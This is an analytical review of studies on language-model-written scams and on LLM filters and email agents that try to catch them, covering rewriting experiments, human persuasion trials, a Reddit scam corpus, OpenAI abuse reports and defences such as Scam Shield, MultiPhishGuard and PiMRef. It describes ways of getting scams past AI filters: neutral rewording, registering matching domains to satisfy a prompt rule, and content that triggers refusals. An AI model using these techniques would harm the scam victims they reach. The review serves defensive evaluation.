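Li and colleagues did measure how close their rewritten phone calls were in meaning to the originals, using a similarity score called BERTScore. The language model BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. The average over the words of the new text is called precision, the average over the words of the original is called recall, and F1 combines the two. BERTScore's precision and recall are different quantities from a filter's precision and recall.

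GPT-4o's rewrites scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on the three measures. Qwen2.5's rewrites often went off topic, and their scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.85, most often near 0.65, so the measures reflect some loss of meaning. But there is no agreed score above which a fraud counts as preserved, so a score of 0.72 is not enough to tell whether GPT-4o's calls would still work.

A similarity score also gives no special weight to the words that carry the fraud. In an invented message of 100 words, ten ask for a payment. If a rewriter deletes those ten words and keeps the other 90, those 90 match perfectly. If the deleted words have a best match of 0.5 each, recall is 0.95, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.97. If a different rewriter keeps all 100 words and adds 100 words of small talk, also with a best match of 0.5 each, precision is 0.75 and recall is 1. F1 is then 0.86, so the message that no longer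 asks for money gets the higher score.

The transcript that Li and colleagues present as proof that rewriting preserved the meaning has a similar problem. In the English translation, the original caller says that accounts at two banks were involved in a case and that a victim has been identified. In the rewritten call, the speaker is curious about how people use their accounts, mentions a friend who had trouble, and hopes to exchange ideas. Li and colleagues point out that banks, accounts and a business licence appear in both. But the rewritten caller no longer sounds like someone with authority over a case, and that authority is probably what would frighten a victim into cooperating.

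Human reviewers can judge whether a rewritten scam is still a scam, but what they catch depends on the question they are asked. To test moderation tools, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate 250 seven-day romance-baiting dialogues and check that the required scam tactics were present. Three experts on these scams reviewed a random 40% of the dialogues and judged whether they accurately reflected the early stages of the fraud. The experts did not test whether anyone would fall for the dialogues, which were new rather than rewrites of real ones.

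*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study at Brigham Young University in which a team that included two cybersecurity professors screened 363 phishing text messages written by students. The team rejected any that were incomplete or clearly unusable, or that didn't ask the recipient to click a link, and 246 passed. Reviewers could screen rewritten scams in a similar way by checking what the recipient would have to do and whether the scammer would gain from it. The internship advert would pass, since it asks for a CV, while the rewritten phone call might not.

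### What people do with AI-written scams

A scam message may persuade fewer people once the urgency is gone, even if it keeps its request. Afane and colleagues argue the opposite, that a calm, professional tone makes recipients less defensive, but they did not test this on people. A user study in the survey by Chen and colleagues gives their argument some indirect support. People found phishing easier to recognise when it relied on scarcity and harder when it appealed to authority. If that holds generally, removing the pressure could make a scam more convincing as well as harder to filter.

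The experiments with people mostly compare AI-written scams with human-written ones. In the Brigham Young study, published in 2024 and revised for a journal in August 2026, 25 people gave personal details such as their job and hobbies. GPT-4 and 99 students then wrote phishing texts for each of them from the same instructions. The students had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. Each participant ranked 12 printed messages, six from each source, and marked the point above which they would intend to click. At first, they did not know that the messages were simulated phishing.

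Participants placed 28.0% of GPT-4's messages above the threshold, compared with 21.3% of the students'. The 95% interval for the 6.7-point difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 in GPT-4's (p = 0.147), so the study does not show that either source was more convincing. The difference shrank when Francia and colleagues adjusted for topic and message length. Topic mattered more than authorship. People intended to click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about things they had posted on social media.

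Press coverage left out the uncertainty. The Utah broadcaster KSL reported that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams, and that AI matched or outperformed humans in 80% of cases. In the paper's comparison of intended clicks, GPT-4 did better for 12 participants, the students did better for seven, and six were ties. GPT-4 therefore matched or beat the students for 18 of 25 participants (72%), while the students matched or beat GPT-4 for 13.

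In a romance-scam study by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, believing that both were human. One was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, and the other was a person with six hours of training in the same tactics, much less practice than real scammers have. On the last day, each partner tried to get the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human. Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more (p = 0.007).

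Those percentages mean that ten people installed the agent's app and four installed the human's. Since every volunteer had both partners, McNemar's test is the right comparison, and its result depends on how many people installed both apps. The statistic is 6 if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, and 2.6 if none of them did, so it could fall on either side of the 3.84 threshold. The agent also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may simply have preferred the productivity app. The result makes it plausible that a friendly agent can persuade people as well as a briefly trained human can, but it is weak evidence that the agent is more than twice as persuasive.

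Neither experiment shows whether rewriting a scam to get past a filter makes fewer people fall for it, because the text messages and week-long chats were written from scratch. A direct test would show people the same scam before and after rewriting and count how many respond to each version.

### Evasion and response on the same messages

None of the studies described so far measures both how often a rewritten message gets past a filter and how often people fall for that same message. Francia and colleagues did not test a filter. Gressel and colleagues tested people and filters on different text. The volunteers chatted with the agent, while the moderation tools judged the 250 generated dialogues. Chen and colleagues note that few studies of AI-generated phishing measure clicks, disclosures or payments.

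Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective check text for harmful content and are not fraud filters. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of generated tax scams but only 2.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of those dialogues, but Gressel and colleagues counted every flag as a false positive because the reason was wrong, and so reported a detection rate of 0.0%. In one case, the tool had classified a friendly joke as harassment. However, it flagged only 0.4% of ordinary chats, so its flags still gave some indication of which conversations were scams.

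Tan and colleagues' tests of email agents come closest to measuring both whether a rewritten scam gets past a filter and whether it still works as a scam. An agent that manages an inbox is both the filter and the potential victim. An email succeeds only if the agent does something harmful, so a rewrite with no fraud left in it would not count. But people may respond to the same email differently than an agent does.

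Without a combined study, one can still calculate how far the response rate could fall before rewriting a scam reduced the number of victims. That number is proportional to the share of messages that get through multiplied by the share of recipients who respond. GPT-3.5 let through 18% of Chang and colleagues' original scams and 33% of the rewrites, so rewriting increases the number of victims only if the new version keeps more than about 55% (18/33) of the original's response rate. Gmail let through 1.8% of the original Nazario emails and 19.5% of the harder rewrites, so there the response rate could fall by about 90% and the scammer would still have more victims.

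The second figure probably exaggerates the scammer's advantage, because the old Nazario emails were easy for Gmail to recognise. A scammer who wrote new messages in the old urgent style would probably get more than 1.8% of them through. To be worthwhile, a rewrite would then have to fool a larger share of the people the urgent version would fool.

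## Evidence from real scams and filters in use

In the experiments, researchers reworded the messages themselves. Real fraud raises two separate questions, whether language models miss the scams that criminals send and whether criminals reword messages to get past a filter. A model can miss a message that nobody disguised, so evidence of missed scams does not show that criminals are rewording them.

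### Scam messages collected from Reddit

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, a University of Florida study, tests models on real scams using screenshots that people posted between June 2020 and December 2025 to four Reddit forums about scams. Public posts are one of the few places where outsiders can read many scam texts, because phone companies do not publish the content of messages and many messaging apps encrypt it.

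The researchers collected 560,708 image links from an archive of Reddit posts, and 396,413 of them still worked. They discarded emails, selfies, desktop screenshots and images too blurred to read, then used software to extract the text from the rest. Two researchers each compared 100 images with the extracted text and found it more than 85% accurate. Joining screenshots from the same conversation left 175,430 exchanges, which the researchers sorted into eight types, mainly by automatic clustering. Three types (fake jobs, romance scams and wrong-number texts) need the victim to reply, while the other five (account and payment notices, online shopping, prizes, parcel deliveries and road tolls) need the victim to click.

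People post messages that look suspicious or funny to them, so the collection is less likely to include scams convincing enough to go unnoticed. Some people also post to ask whether a message is a scam, and no filtering step removes the messages that are genuine. A model that correctly passes one of these is marked wrong.

The figures for individual scam types are less reliable than those for the whole collection. One table in the paper adds up to 139,984 exchanges and another to 189,835. The number of romance scams rises from 2,050 in 2024 to 39,162 in 2025, and part of that nineteenfold increase may come from how the exchanges were sorted into types.

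### Four models and a one-line prompt

The researchers tested GPT-5 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and ran three open models themselves: Meta's LLaMA 3.3 and LLaMA 4 Scout, and Mistral Fraud, which its developer had fine-tuned on synthetic fraud transcripts. They asked every model, "Does this text look like a scam or not?" and told it to answer with one of two labels. For genuine messages, they used Topical Chat, a collection of more than 230,000 texts from Amazon's Alexa project in which people chat about everyday subjects.

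| | Recall | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.2% | 18.8% | Relatively low |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 81–86% | 14–19% | Relatively low |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Mistral Fraud | At least 81.2% | At most 18.8% | 60.2% |

The ranges for LLaMA 4 follow from the paper's statements that it missed more than twice as many scams as LLaMA 3.3 and that GPT-5 missed the most. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be calculated from the same rates. On the test's mix of messages, it would be about 99% for LLaMA 3.3, the best of the four models, and 51% to 56% for Mistral Fraud. If only one message in 100 were a scam, precision would fall to about 65% for LLaMA 3.3 and under 2% for Mistral Fraud.

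Real false alarm rates are probably higher still. Everyday conversations, like the genuine mail in Afane and colleagues' test, are easy to tell from fraud by topic, but genuine bank alerts, delivery notices and messages from recruiters are much harder to distinguish.

Newer or more specialised models did not do better here. LLaMA 4 Scout is larger and newer than LLaMA 3.3, but it missed more than twice as many scams. Mistral Fraud, the only model trained to detect fraud, flagged most of the genuine conversations. Its training on invented transcripts may have led it to treat ordinary conversation as suspicious.

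The paper concludes that none of the models is accurate enough to deploy, because working spam filters typically keep the rates of both misses and false alarms below 1%. That benchmark comes from research on text-message spam published in 2007 and 2012. Spam is easier to define than fraud, and a phone maker might accept more misses in a tool that only adds a warning. LLaMA 3.3 met the 1% benchmark for false alarms, at least on this easy set of genuine messages.

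Azure also refused to process 6,149 of the scam exchanges sent to GPT-5, or 3.5%, on the grounds that they contained inappropriate content such as profanity. If GPT-5's 18.8% miss rate leaves these out, about 22% of the scams produced no warning. Nobody had altered these messages to cause a refusal, but the researchers point out that a scammer could. A filter that delivers refused messages by default would let all 6,149 through, while one that holds them for review would also hold genuine messages that contain swearing.

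### Openers that ask for nothing

Wrong-number scams were the hardest for all four models, and romance scams were also hard. Parcel and toll scams were among the easiest. Many parcel texts come from phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals buy, and 2,646 of the exchanges used nearly the same script with a different delivery company's name. A model that has seen the script once, or even a simple text-matching rule, can recognise the next copy.

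A wrong-number scam typically opens with a name and a general greeting, which the scammer does not need to reword to get past a filter. A better model would be little better at judging the opener from its text alone, because the evidence of fraud comes later in the conversation. In the wrong-number conversations that involved Thai phone numbers, for instance, the scammer always ended by promoting a fake cryptocurrency or trading platform.

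However, the researchers had joined screenshots from the same conversation, so the experiment did not test openers alone. A model may sometimes have read a long exchange containing evidence of fraud and still passed it. The paper attributes the misses to the range of topics, which change with the victim's replies. To find out how much the opener contributes to the misses, researchers could give a model the first message, then add one message at a time and record when the verdict changes.

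The mix of scams also affects a filter's average performance. Posts about reply-based scams grew by about 100% a year over the period, compared with 57% for click-based scams, and now make up about half of the collection. If the same shift is happening in the messages people receive, a filter's overall recall will decline even if neither the filter nor the wording of any type of scam changes. Reddit posts are an uncertain guide to what people receive, because people may also have become more likely to report reply-based scams.

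### Links, phone numbers and accounts

A filter in use can check more than a message's words, including any links it contains. The Reddit researchers used VirusTotal, a service that pools verdicts from more than 70 security products, to look up 31,288 links from the messages. VirusTotal had no analysis of 22,344 of them, and no product had ever flagged 5,729 of the remaining 8,944, so only about one link in ten had been flagged. Of the links from 2025, 90% had no analysis.

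These figures probably make link checking look worse than it is. Software read the links from screenshots, and a single misread letter produces an address that VirusTotal has no record of. Other links led to Google, WhatsApp or Telegram, which security products have good reason not to flag. Phone companies and mail providers also keep their own lists of bad addresses, which may be more complete than VirusTotal's records. Still, scammers of every type used link shorteners, which hide the real destination. The 15 most common domains accounted for only 21% of the links, so blocking a few sites would not stop much.

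Phone numbers are weak evidence too. The researchers extracted 16,745 numbers from 106 countries, and about 81% belonged to the numbering system that covers the United States and Canada. Scammers can rent or fake such numbers, so recipients can learn little about a sender from a familiar area code.

Messaging companies can also act against accounts, regardless of message content. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a scam centre, probably in Cambodia, that sent bulk text messages to US numbers inviting people to join investment groups on WhatsApp. WhatsApp banned the groups. The scammers then used ChatGPT to write messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them. Large scam centres usually try to start again after a ban, with some changes to their behaviour, so blocking accounts slows them down but doesn't necessarily stop them.

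### How much malicious email language models write

There was little early evidence of criminals using language models. *Malla* (2024), a study of chatbots and similar services sold for criminal purposes, compared 71 phishing emails reported after November 2022 with text that such services had produced. None was similar enough to attribute to them. With a sample this small, these services could still have produced up to about 4% of phishing emails, and the comparison would not have detected emails written with an ordinary chatbot.

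Wei Hao and others at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda later conducted a much larger study, covering hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that by April 2025 language models wrote 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to make a payment. The second figure is more relevant to fraud, since much spam is only unwanted advertising.

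Nobody can look at an email and know for certain whether a person wrote it. The researchers therefore relied on the fact that almost no email text came from a language model before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. If a detector flags an email from before that date, the flag is almost certainly a mistake, and the share of such flags gives the detector's false alarm rate, f. If the detector catches a share r of the AI-written emails and flags a share m of all current emails, the true AI-written share p satisfies

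m = p × r + (1 − p) × f

so that

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

Since r cannot be more than 1, p is at least (m − f) / (1 − f). For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of old emails and flags 40% of new ones, at least 39% of the new emails are AI-written. If the detector catches only 80% of AI-written text, the share is about 49%. This is why the researchers could describe 51% and 14% as cautious minimum estimates.

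The method depends on human writing staying roughly as it was in 2022. If people who write their own spam have started to copy the style of AI-written messages, f has risen and the estimate is too high. Scammers who remove the typical signs of AI text would make the estimate too low.

Industry figures are higher. Chen and colleagues cite a report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. This can't be compared with the 51% or the 14%, because phishing, spam and business email compromise are different categories, and an email can show "signs of AI use" without having been written by a language model. They also cite $10.3 million in reported losses from phishing that involved language models in 2025. This is less than 0.1% of the FBI's total for internet fraud that year, but victims seldom know how a scammer wrote a message, so the figure is bound to be far too low.

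### Polished emails that keep their urgency

The AI-written emails in Hao's study were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language, but the two groups did not differ significantly in urgency. In urgency, the result is quite unlike Afane and colleagues' rewriting, which removed cues such as urgency, and closer to Hasan and colleagues' polishing, which kept every request.

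But the study contains only emails that Barracuda had detected. If a calmer tone helped an email get past Barracuda's filter, that email would be missing from the data. The detected emails would still be as urgent as before, so the finding does not rule out that some senders evade the filter by removing the urgency.

Some of the spam emails appeared to be reworded versions of one another. Barracuda interprets this as attackers testing which wordings get past defences and persuade more people to click. Barracuda, which sells email security, observed the variants but is guessing at the motive. The senders may have varied the wording to avoid filters that look for identical copies, or only to learn which version sells better. To show that they were testing a filter, researchers would need to see them drop the versions that it blocked.

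In TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, Hao says that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and reduce errors. But in a Columbia Engineering announcement, he says that they use it mainly to improve the quality of their emails and are not changing their strategies. The text of the emails supports the claim about quality, though it cannot show why the senders wanted better text. A scammer writing in a second language, for example, has an obvious reason that has nothing to do with filters.

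### What scammers ask language models for

OpenAI can see what scammers type into ChatGPT, so its reports are better evidence of their motives than the finished emails are. *Operation “Wrong Number”* (OpenAI, 2025) describes accounts, probably belonging to a group in Cambodia, that offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. Most of their requests to ChatGPT were for translation, typically of a victim's message into Chinese and of their reply into the victim's language, such as English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole.

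ChatGPT wrote the opening text message. The first follow-up messages on WhatsApp and Telegram do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models, and were standard text that would suit any conversation. A scammer worried about text filters would have a reason to vary these messages as well.

Scammers used language models in much the same way in later cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers had ChatGPT write opening messages that might be more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. In one scheme, fake lawyers offered to recover money people had lost to earlier scams, and translation was again their most common request to ChatGPT. They also asked for replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer. Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, describes the most common misuse as "basic translation work" in Fox News'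 *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*.

Translation can still affect a filter. Hasan and colleagues' longer prompt listed clumsy grammar as a warning sign, and a fluent translation removes it, whether or not the scammer is thinking about filters. The signs that come from the fraud itself remain. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that promised guaranteed returns, told people to keep conversations secret and urged them to act before an invented bonus expired. These scammers had a language model available but kept the cues that the laboratory rewriters removed, probably because they use pressure to get people to pay.

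The clearest example of deliberate disguise comes from OpenAI, which reports that groups probably based in Cambodia told ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its output, possibly because people online had begun to treat them as a sign of AI writing. This small change hides the use of AI, so it would hardly affect a filter that looks for payment demands, but it might affect a detector of AI-written text, like those in Hao's study.

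OpenAI's evidence covers only accounts that the company identified and banned. A scammer who wanted to test wordings against a filter could run an open model on a private computer, where no company would see the requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the people the company banned, who included spies and propagandists as well as scammers, increasingly appeared to be using several models. The reports are therefore good evidence that many scammers use language models for translation and routine writing, but much weaker evidence that few of them try to evade filters.

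The Reddit messages provide some independent evidence. Thousands of people received nearly identical parcel scams, and the researchers think scammers reuse scripts because the scripts work and message content is not strongly filtered. If filters regularly blocked these texts for their wording, scammers would have more reason to vary them. However, such close copies make up less than 5% of the collection, and some prize and wrong-number messages differed only in names and synonyms. Scammers may have made these small changes to avoid duplicate detection, or different people may have adapted the same script.

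### Why outsiders cannot measure a deployed filter

A filter's miss rate in use is the number of scams it delivered divided by the number it received. Barracuda's data cover scams that a filter stopped, while the Reddit collection contains mostly scams that reached someone's phone. Neither source is enough to calculate a miss rate, and they cannot be combined because they cover different kinds of message.

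Scams that a phone company or messaging app had already blocked were unlikely to end up as screenshots on Reddit, so the four models judged mostly scams that had got past those filters. A model may therefore have missed a larger share of these scams than it would of all the scams that criminals sent. A language model that works behind an existing filter would also see mostly the scams that the filter had missed.

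Outsiders can test filters by sending them messages, as Afane and colleagues did with Gmail and Proofpoint. Researchers at Teesside University tested 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4 on three major email platforms. A miss rate measured on 63 emails has a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points either way. A larger test would reduce that margin, but the result would still apply only to the researchers' emails and accounts.

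Many people now use chatbots to check whether a message is a scam. OpenAI says that this happens millions of times a month, and estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for fraud. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT had correctly identified the scam. The report has no figure for how often ChatGPT called a scam genuine. Such errors would be hard to count, because a person who is wrongly reassured may never report the mistake.

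## Experiments that change the filter: prompts, retraining and added evidence

An operator who wants a language model to catch more rewritten scams can change its instructions, train it further, or give it evidence besides the wording of the message. Small early trials of changed instructions and further training had mixed results. Rewritten examples in the prompt helped two of the three models that Chang and colleagues tested, and retraining helped Afane and colleagues' word-based classifiers, though that test did not measure false alarms. Researchers have since reported larger gains, but mostly on messages that resemble the ones the defence was built for.

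### System prompts for email agents

A system prompt is a standing instruction that describes a model's role and comes before every message it reads. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much this instruction matters when a model managing an inbox must decide whether to follow or block the link in an email. Eleven models judged the same 2,000 emails under ten different system prompts each, giving 220,000 verdicts. Litvak left out the largest reasoning models as too slow and expensive for sorting email.

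Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the emails. The 1,000 phishing emails contained real malicious links from two public lists. The 1,000 genuine ones contained no urgent language and no requests for verification or passwords, so they were probably easier to recognise as genuine than real password resets and security notices. The table shows results for six of the ten sets of instructions, averaged over the 11 models.

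| Instructions to the model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Recall minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and err on the side of caution | 7% | 57% | 36 points |
| Process the inbox efficiently, separating safe links from phishing | 30% | 30% | 40 points |
| Decide whether the user should click | 43% | 23% | 34 points |
| Treat shared documents and updates as normal office traffic | 37% | 32% | 31 points |
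| Be helpful and avoid blocking legitimate requests | 40% | 36% | 25 points |
| Assist a busy executive without excessive checking | 55% | 26% | 19 points |

The miss rate varies by a factor of eight, but much of the variation comes from how readily the models block email of any kind. The cautious instructions and the bare question in the third row differ by 36 points in miss rate but only two points in the last column. Telling a model to be careful therefore made it stricter but not much better at distinguishing phishing from genuine mail.

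The paper's 97% failure rate is the share of phishing emails that a single model, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, missed under the busy-executive instructions, which told it, in effect, not to spend time checking. With the cautious instructions, the same model missed less than 1% of the phishing but wrongly blocked about 83% of the genuine emails, a rate calculated from the improvement Litvak reports for a later prompt. Over the other five sets of instructions, its average recall works out at about 20%, with a false alarm rate below 2%. The 97% figure doesn't measure the effect of rewriting, since Litvak changed the instructions but not the emails. One passage in the paper attributes failures above 97% to "adversarially optimized" prompts, but another describes the busy-executive prompt as a natural default for a productivity assistant. The second description fits the prompt's wording better.

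Litvak then looked for instructions that would lower both error rates at once. In the most successful ones, the model compared the sender's domain with the link's domain, because most phishing emails come from one domain and link to another. With this rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the genuine ones.

The rule suited the test emails unusually well, because the two domains matched in 98.4% of the genuine ones. Many genuine emails link to other domains, for example to a shared document or a video meeting. When Litvak tried the rule on 100 more genuine emails of this kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89.

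A scammer can also satisfy the rule without rewording the email, by registering a domain, which costs about $10 a year, and using it for both the address and the link. The phishing set contained 73 emails of this type. With the rule, GPT-4o-mini caught 30.1% of these and 98.7% of the other phishing emails. Average recall across all 11 models was 43.1% on the 73 and 84.6% on the others. With the bare question, the models did better on the 73 than on the others (81.2% against 54.9%), so the rule caused the weakness.

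Litvak attributes the failure to faithful obedience to instructions and says that 98% of 281 longer replies that wrongly approved these emails cited the matching domains. That figure comes from a search that also counted phrases such as "no red flags", and the paper's own breakdown gives 65%. The comparison with the bare question is better evidence for this explanation.

A revised prompt let the model block an email whose domains matched if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the 73 emails and wrongly blocked 8.2% of the genuine ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9% but wrongly blocked 67.6% of the genuine emails, so a prompt that works for one model can make another unusable. Nobody wrote new emails to get past the revised prompt, which checks how established the domain seems, whether the email asks for something sensitive and whether the context is plausible. A scammer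 could write with all of these checks in mind.

The paper's last test used ten of the hardest emails, chosen because all three models tested had already let them through under the same prompt. High miss rates were therefore bound to follow, and the models missed the emails at rates of 70% to 90%. Litvak takes this as evidence of a limit on what prompts can do, but the models' reasoning is more informative. For example, GPT-4o-mini called a domain that an attacker had registered "established". The models had no way to look up a domain's age or owner, and different instructions would not supply that information.

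### Scam Shield: voting and fine-tuning

*Scam Shield*, which Chang's group released in November 2025, changes the model itself. The researchers collected 5,000 messages and expanded them to 20,000, divided equally among original scams, rewritten scams and genuine messages. A program did part of the expansion by replacing words with synonyms, deleting about one word in ten, and shuffling sentences. For the rewritten scams, the researchers also had an automated assistant rephrase messages in a neutral tone without the obvious signs of fraud.

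They then fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains small matrices added to it. These matrices contain about 8.4 million parameters, or 0.1% of the model's total. The finished system handles each message in up to four steps.

1. Four conventional classifiers judge the message: a decision tree, two methods that combine many trees (random forest and XGBoost), and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training messages.
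2. If all four agree, their verdict is final.
3. If they disagree, the fine-tuned LLaMA model decides by answering yes or no.
4. If LLaMA's reply contains neither word, the majority of the four decides, and the nearest-neighbour classifier breaks a tie.

The table shows the results on rewritten scams. The false alarm rates are estimates from the other three columns.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false alarm rate |
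|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B before tuning, with examples in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 51% |
| LLaMA 8B after tuning, no examples | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 9% |
| LLaMA 8B after tuning, with voting | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 5% |

The largest gain is in false alarms, as LLaMA flagged about half of the genuine messages before tuning and fewer than one in ten afterwards. If the test used the 126 rewrites in the group's collection, the three-point gain in recall from voting is about four messages, which is too few to be meaningful.

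Voting also saved time. On a laptop, the full system took 0.83 seconds per message, compared with 1.91 seconds for the tuned model alone. If the four classifiers take almost no time, the system sent about 43% of the messages to LLaMA. A rewritten scam that fools all four classifiers would never reach LLaMA, and *Scam Shield* does not report how many of the system's errors came from unanimous votes.

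The system caught only 73% of romance scams and 77% of lottery scams, but over 97% of pet and loan scams. The paper describes the romance F1 of 0.84 as fairly high, but a recall of 0.73 with no false alarms gives the same F1. The same holds for the other types, so these tests probably contained only scams, and the F1 scores add nothing to the recall figures.

### How similar the training and test messages were

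A fine-tuned model can do well on a test simply because the test resembles the training data, and here the resemblance was close. *Scam Shield* used Chang and colleagues' 2024 collection as its test set, and both papers took their messages from the same three Kaggle datasets and from ScamWarners. The training rewrites followed nearly the same instructions as the test rewrites, with an added ban on placeholders such as "[Your Name]". *Scam Shield* calls the two sets distinct but describes no check for messages that appear in both, or for training and test messages derived from the same original.

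Rewrites made by the same method may also share accidental features. Chang and colleagues printed a rewritten internship advert and a rewritten loan offer, both signed James Armitage, but only the original advert contains that name. If names or stock phrases recur across the rewrites, a model could learn to recognise them without learning anything about fraud.

The nearest-neighbour classifier's results are indirect evidence that the test messages resembled the training messages. On its own, it had an accuracy of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.87, against 0.87 and 0.86 for the tuned language model. It learns no general idea of a scam and only looks for similar messages it has seen before, so it should do well on messages close to its training data and badly on new disguises. But it would also do well if the genuine messages were about different things from the scams, so the result does not prove that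 the training and test messages overlapped. Either way, the test would be easier than filtering a real scammer's messages.

The researchers also tested the tuned model on two other collections, which contain ordinary spam rather than rewritten scams. Its accuracy was 0.88 on the first, the SMS Spam Collection, and 0.82 on the second. About 87% of the messages in the SMS Spam Collection are genuine, so if the test used the whole collection, a program that labelled every message genuine would have scored about as well.

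The doubtful accuracy of 0.78 for GPT-3.5 also exaggerates the tuned model's lead, which is nine points on that figure but only four on the 0.83 in the 2024 paper. Precision is 0.85 in *Scam Shield* and 0.88 in the 2024 paper. Both papers report an F1 of 0.82, which fits only the older value, so the newer figures are probably copying errors. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a poor small model usable for familiar messages, but it provides little evidence about new disguises.

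### An agent that rewrites emails during training

A fixed set of rewrites gives the filter one style of disguise to learn. Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPhishGuard*, instead put an attacker into the training process. Three copies of GPT-4o examine each email. One reads only the text, one only the links, and one only the sender details and other header information. Each returns a verdict with a confidence score, and the system combines the three as

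y = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where p is each agent's estimate that the email is phishing and the weights w add up to 1. The weights differ from email to email. A small program chooses them using features such as the number of links, and learns by reinforcement, receiving a reward when the final verdict is correct.

A fourth copy of GPT-4o acts as the attacker. It rewords phishing emails to get them past the system and uses the system's mistakes to improve its next attempts. It also rewrites genuine emails to look slightly suspicious without becoming fraudulent. Few other studies do this, and it may keep the system from flagging every businesslike message.

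Training on the rewritten emails changes how much weight the system gives to the text, the link and the sender, but it doesn't change GPT-4o. If the text agent misses a politely rewritten scam, the system can't improve that agent, but it can learn to rely more on the link and the sender. That would be a sensible response to the rewriting in the example that Xue and colleagues print, which changes most of the wording but leaves the suspicious link and sender's address as they were.

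Xue and colleagues tested the system on 979 phishing and 3,000 genuine emails, and repeated the test after removing one part at a time.

| Version | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.80% | 2.73% |
| Without the rewriting agent | 98.77% | 6.00% |
| Without the link agent | 97.96% | 11.33% |
| Without the header agent | 97.14% | 5.83% |

With the rewriting agent, the system missed two phishing emails instead of 12 and wrongly flagged 82 genuine ones instead of 180. Most of the improvement was in false alarms, perhaps because the training data included suspicious-looking genuine emails. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because both versions judged the same emails. The link agent made a bigger difference.

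But the test emails came from ordinary public collections, and none had been reworded. The paper concludes that the rewriting agent makes the system better at catching evasive phishing, though the experiment did not test this. The paper does not describe how it separated the training emails from the test emails. Also, 402 of the phishing emails date from 2024, while the genuine ones come from collections of 2008 or earlier, so an agent that reads headers could partly be telling old mail from new rather than phishing from genuine mail.

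### Checking who sent the message

Links and headers are harder to disguise than wording, but GPT-4o still had to guess whether they looked right. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, replaced the guess with a lookup. Their system first finds the identity that an email claims, using a small language model trained to mark names in the sender field, subject and body. It then looks the name up in a list of 3,650 organisations and the domains from which they send mail. For an email that claims to come from a colleague, it compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. Finally, it checks whether the email asks the reader to do something, such as click, reply or open a file. If d is the sender's actual domain and D is the set of official domains for the claimed name, the system flags the email when

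d is not in D, and the email contains a request to act.

An email that claims to be an invitation from the ACM CCS conference but comes from an address at ccs.xyz fails the check, because that is not one of the organisation's official domains. Rewording the email does not help. The scammer can drop the urgency, fix the grammar and add small talk, but must still name the organisation, because the name persuades the recipient. The scammer also cannot normally send from the organisation's real domain, because mail systems can use the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards to verify that an email comes from the domain in its address. *PiMRef* relies on these standards to stop forged addresses.

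The domain rule in Litvak's prompts compares the sender's domain with the link's domain, both of which a scammer chooses. Liu and colleagues instead compare the sender's domain with a list that the scammer does not control.

The system caught 91.2% and 93.1% of the emails in two collections of real phishing emails. It wrongly flagged 25 of 2,103 genuine emails, or 1.19%. The paper's abstract gives 0.81%, but the results table lists that as the rate for SpamAssassin, so 1.19% is the better figure. In a collection of 90,155 older genuine emails, the system wrongly flagged 0.28%.

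Liu and colleagues also had a language model write 14,672 personalised phishing emails to researchers, written as invitations from real organisations. *PiMRef* caught 86.4% of them. To check that it was not merely recognising the emails' common layout, they asked GPT-4o to rearrange 500 of them while keeping the claimed identity, the link and the purpose. *PiMRef* caught 81.0% of the rearranged emails. ChatSpamDetector, an earlier system that prompts GPT-4, caught 47.6%, down from 76.0% on the full set. They also rewrote 500 genuine emails in the style of the phishing ones, and *PiMRef* flagged none.

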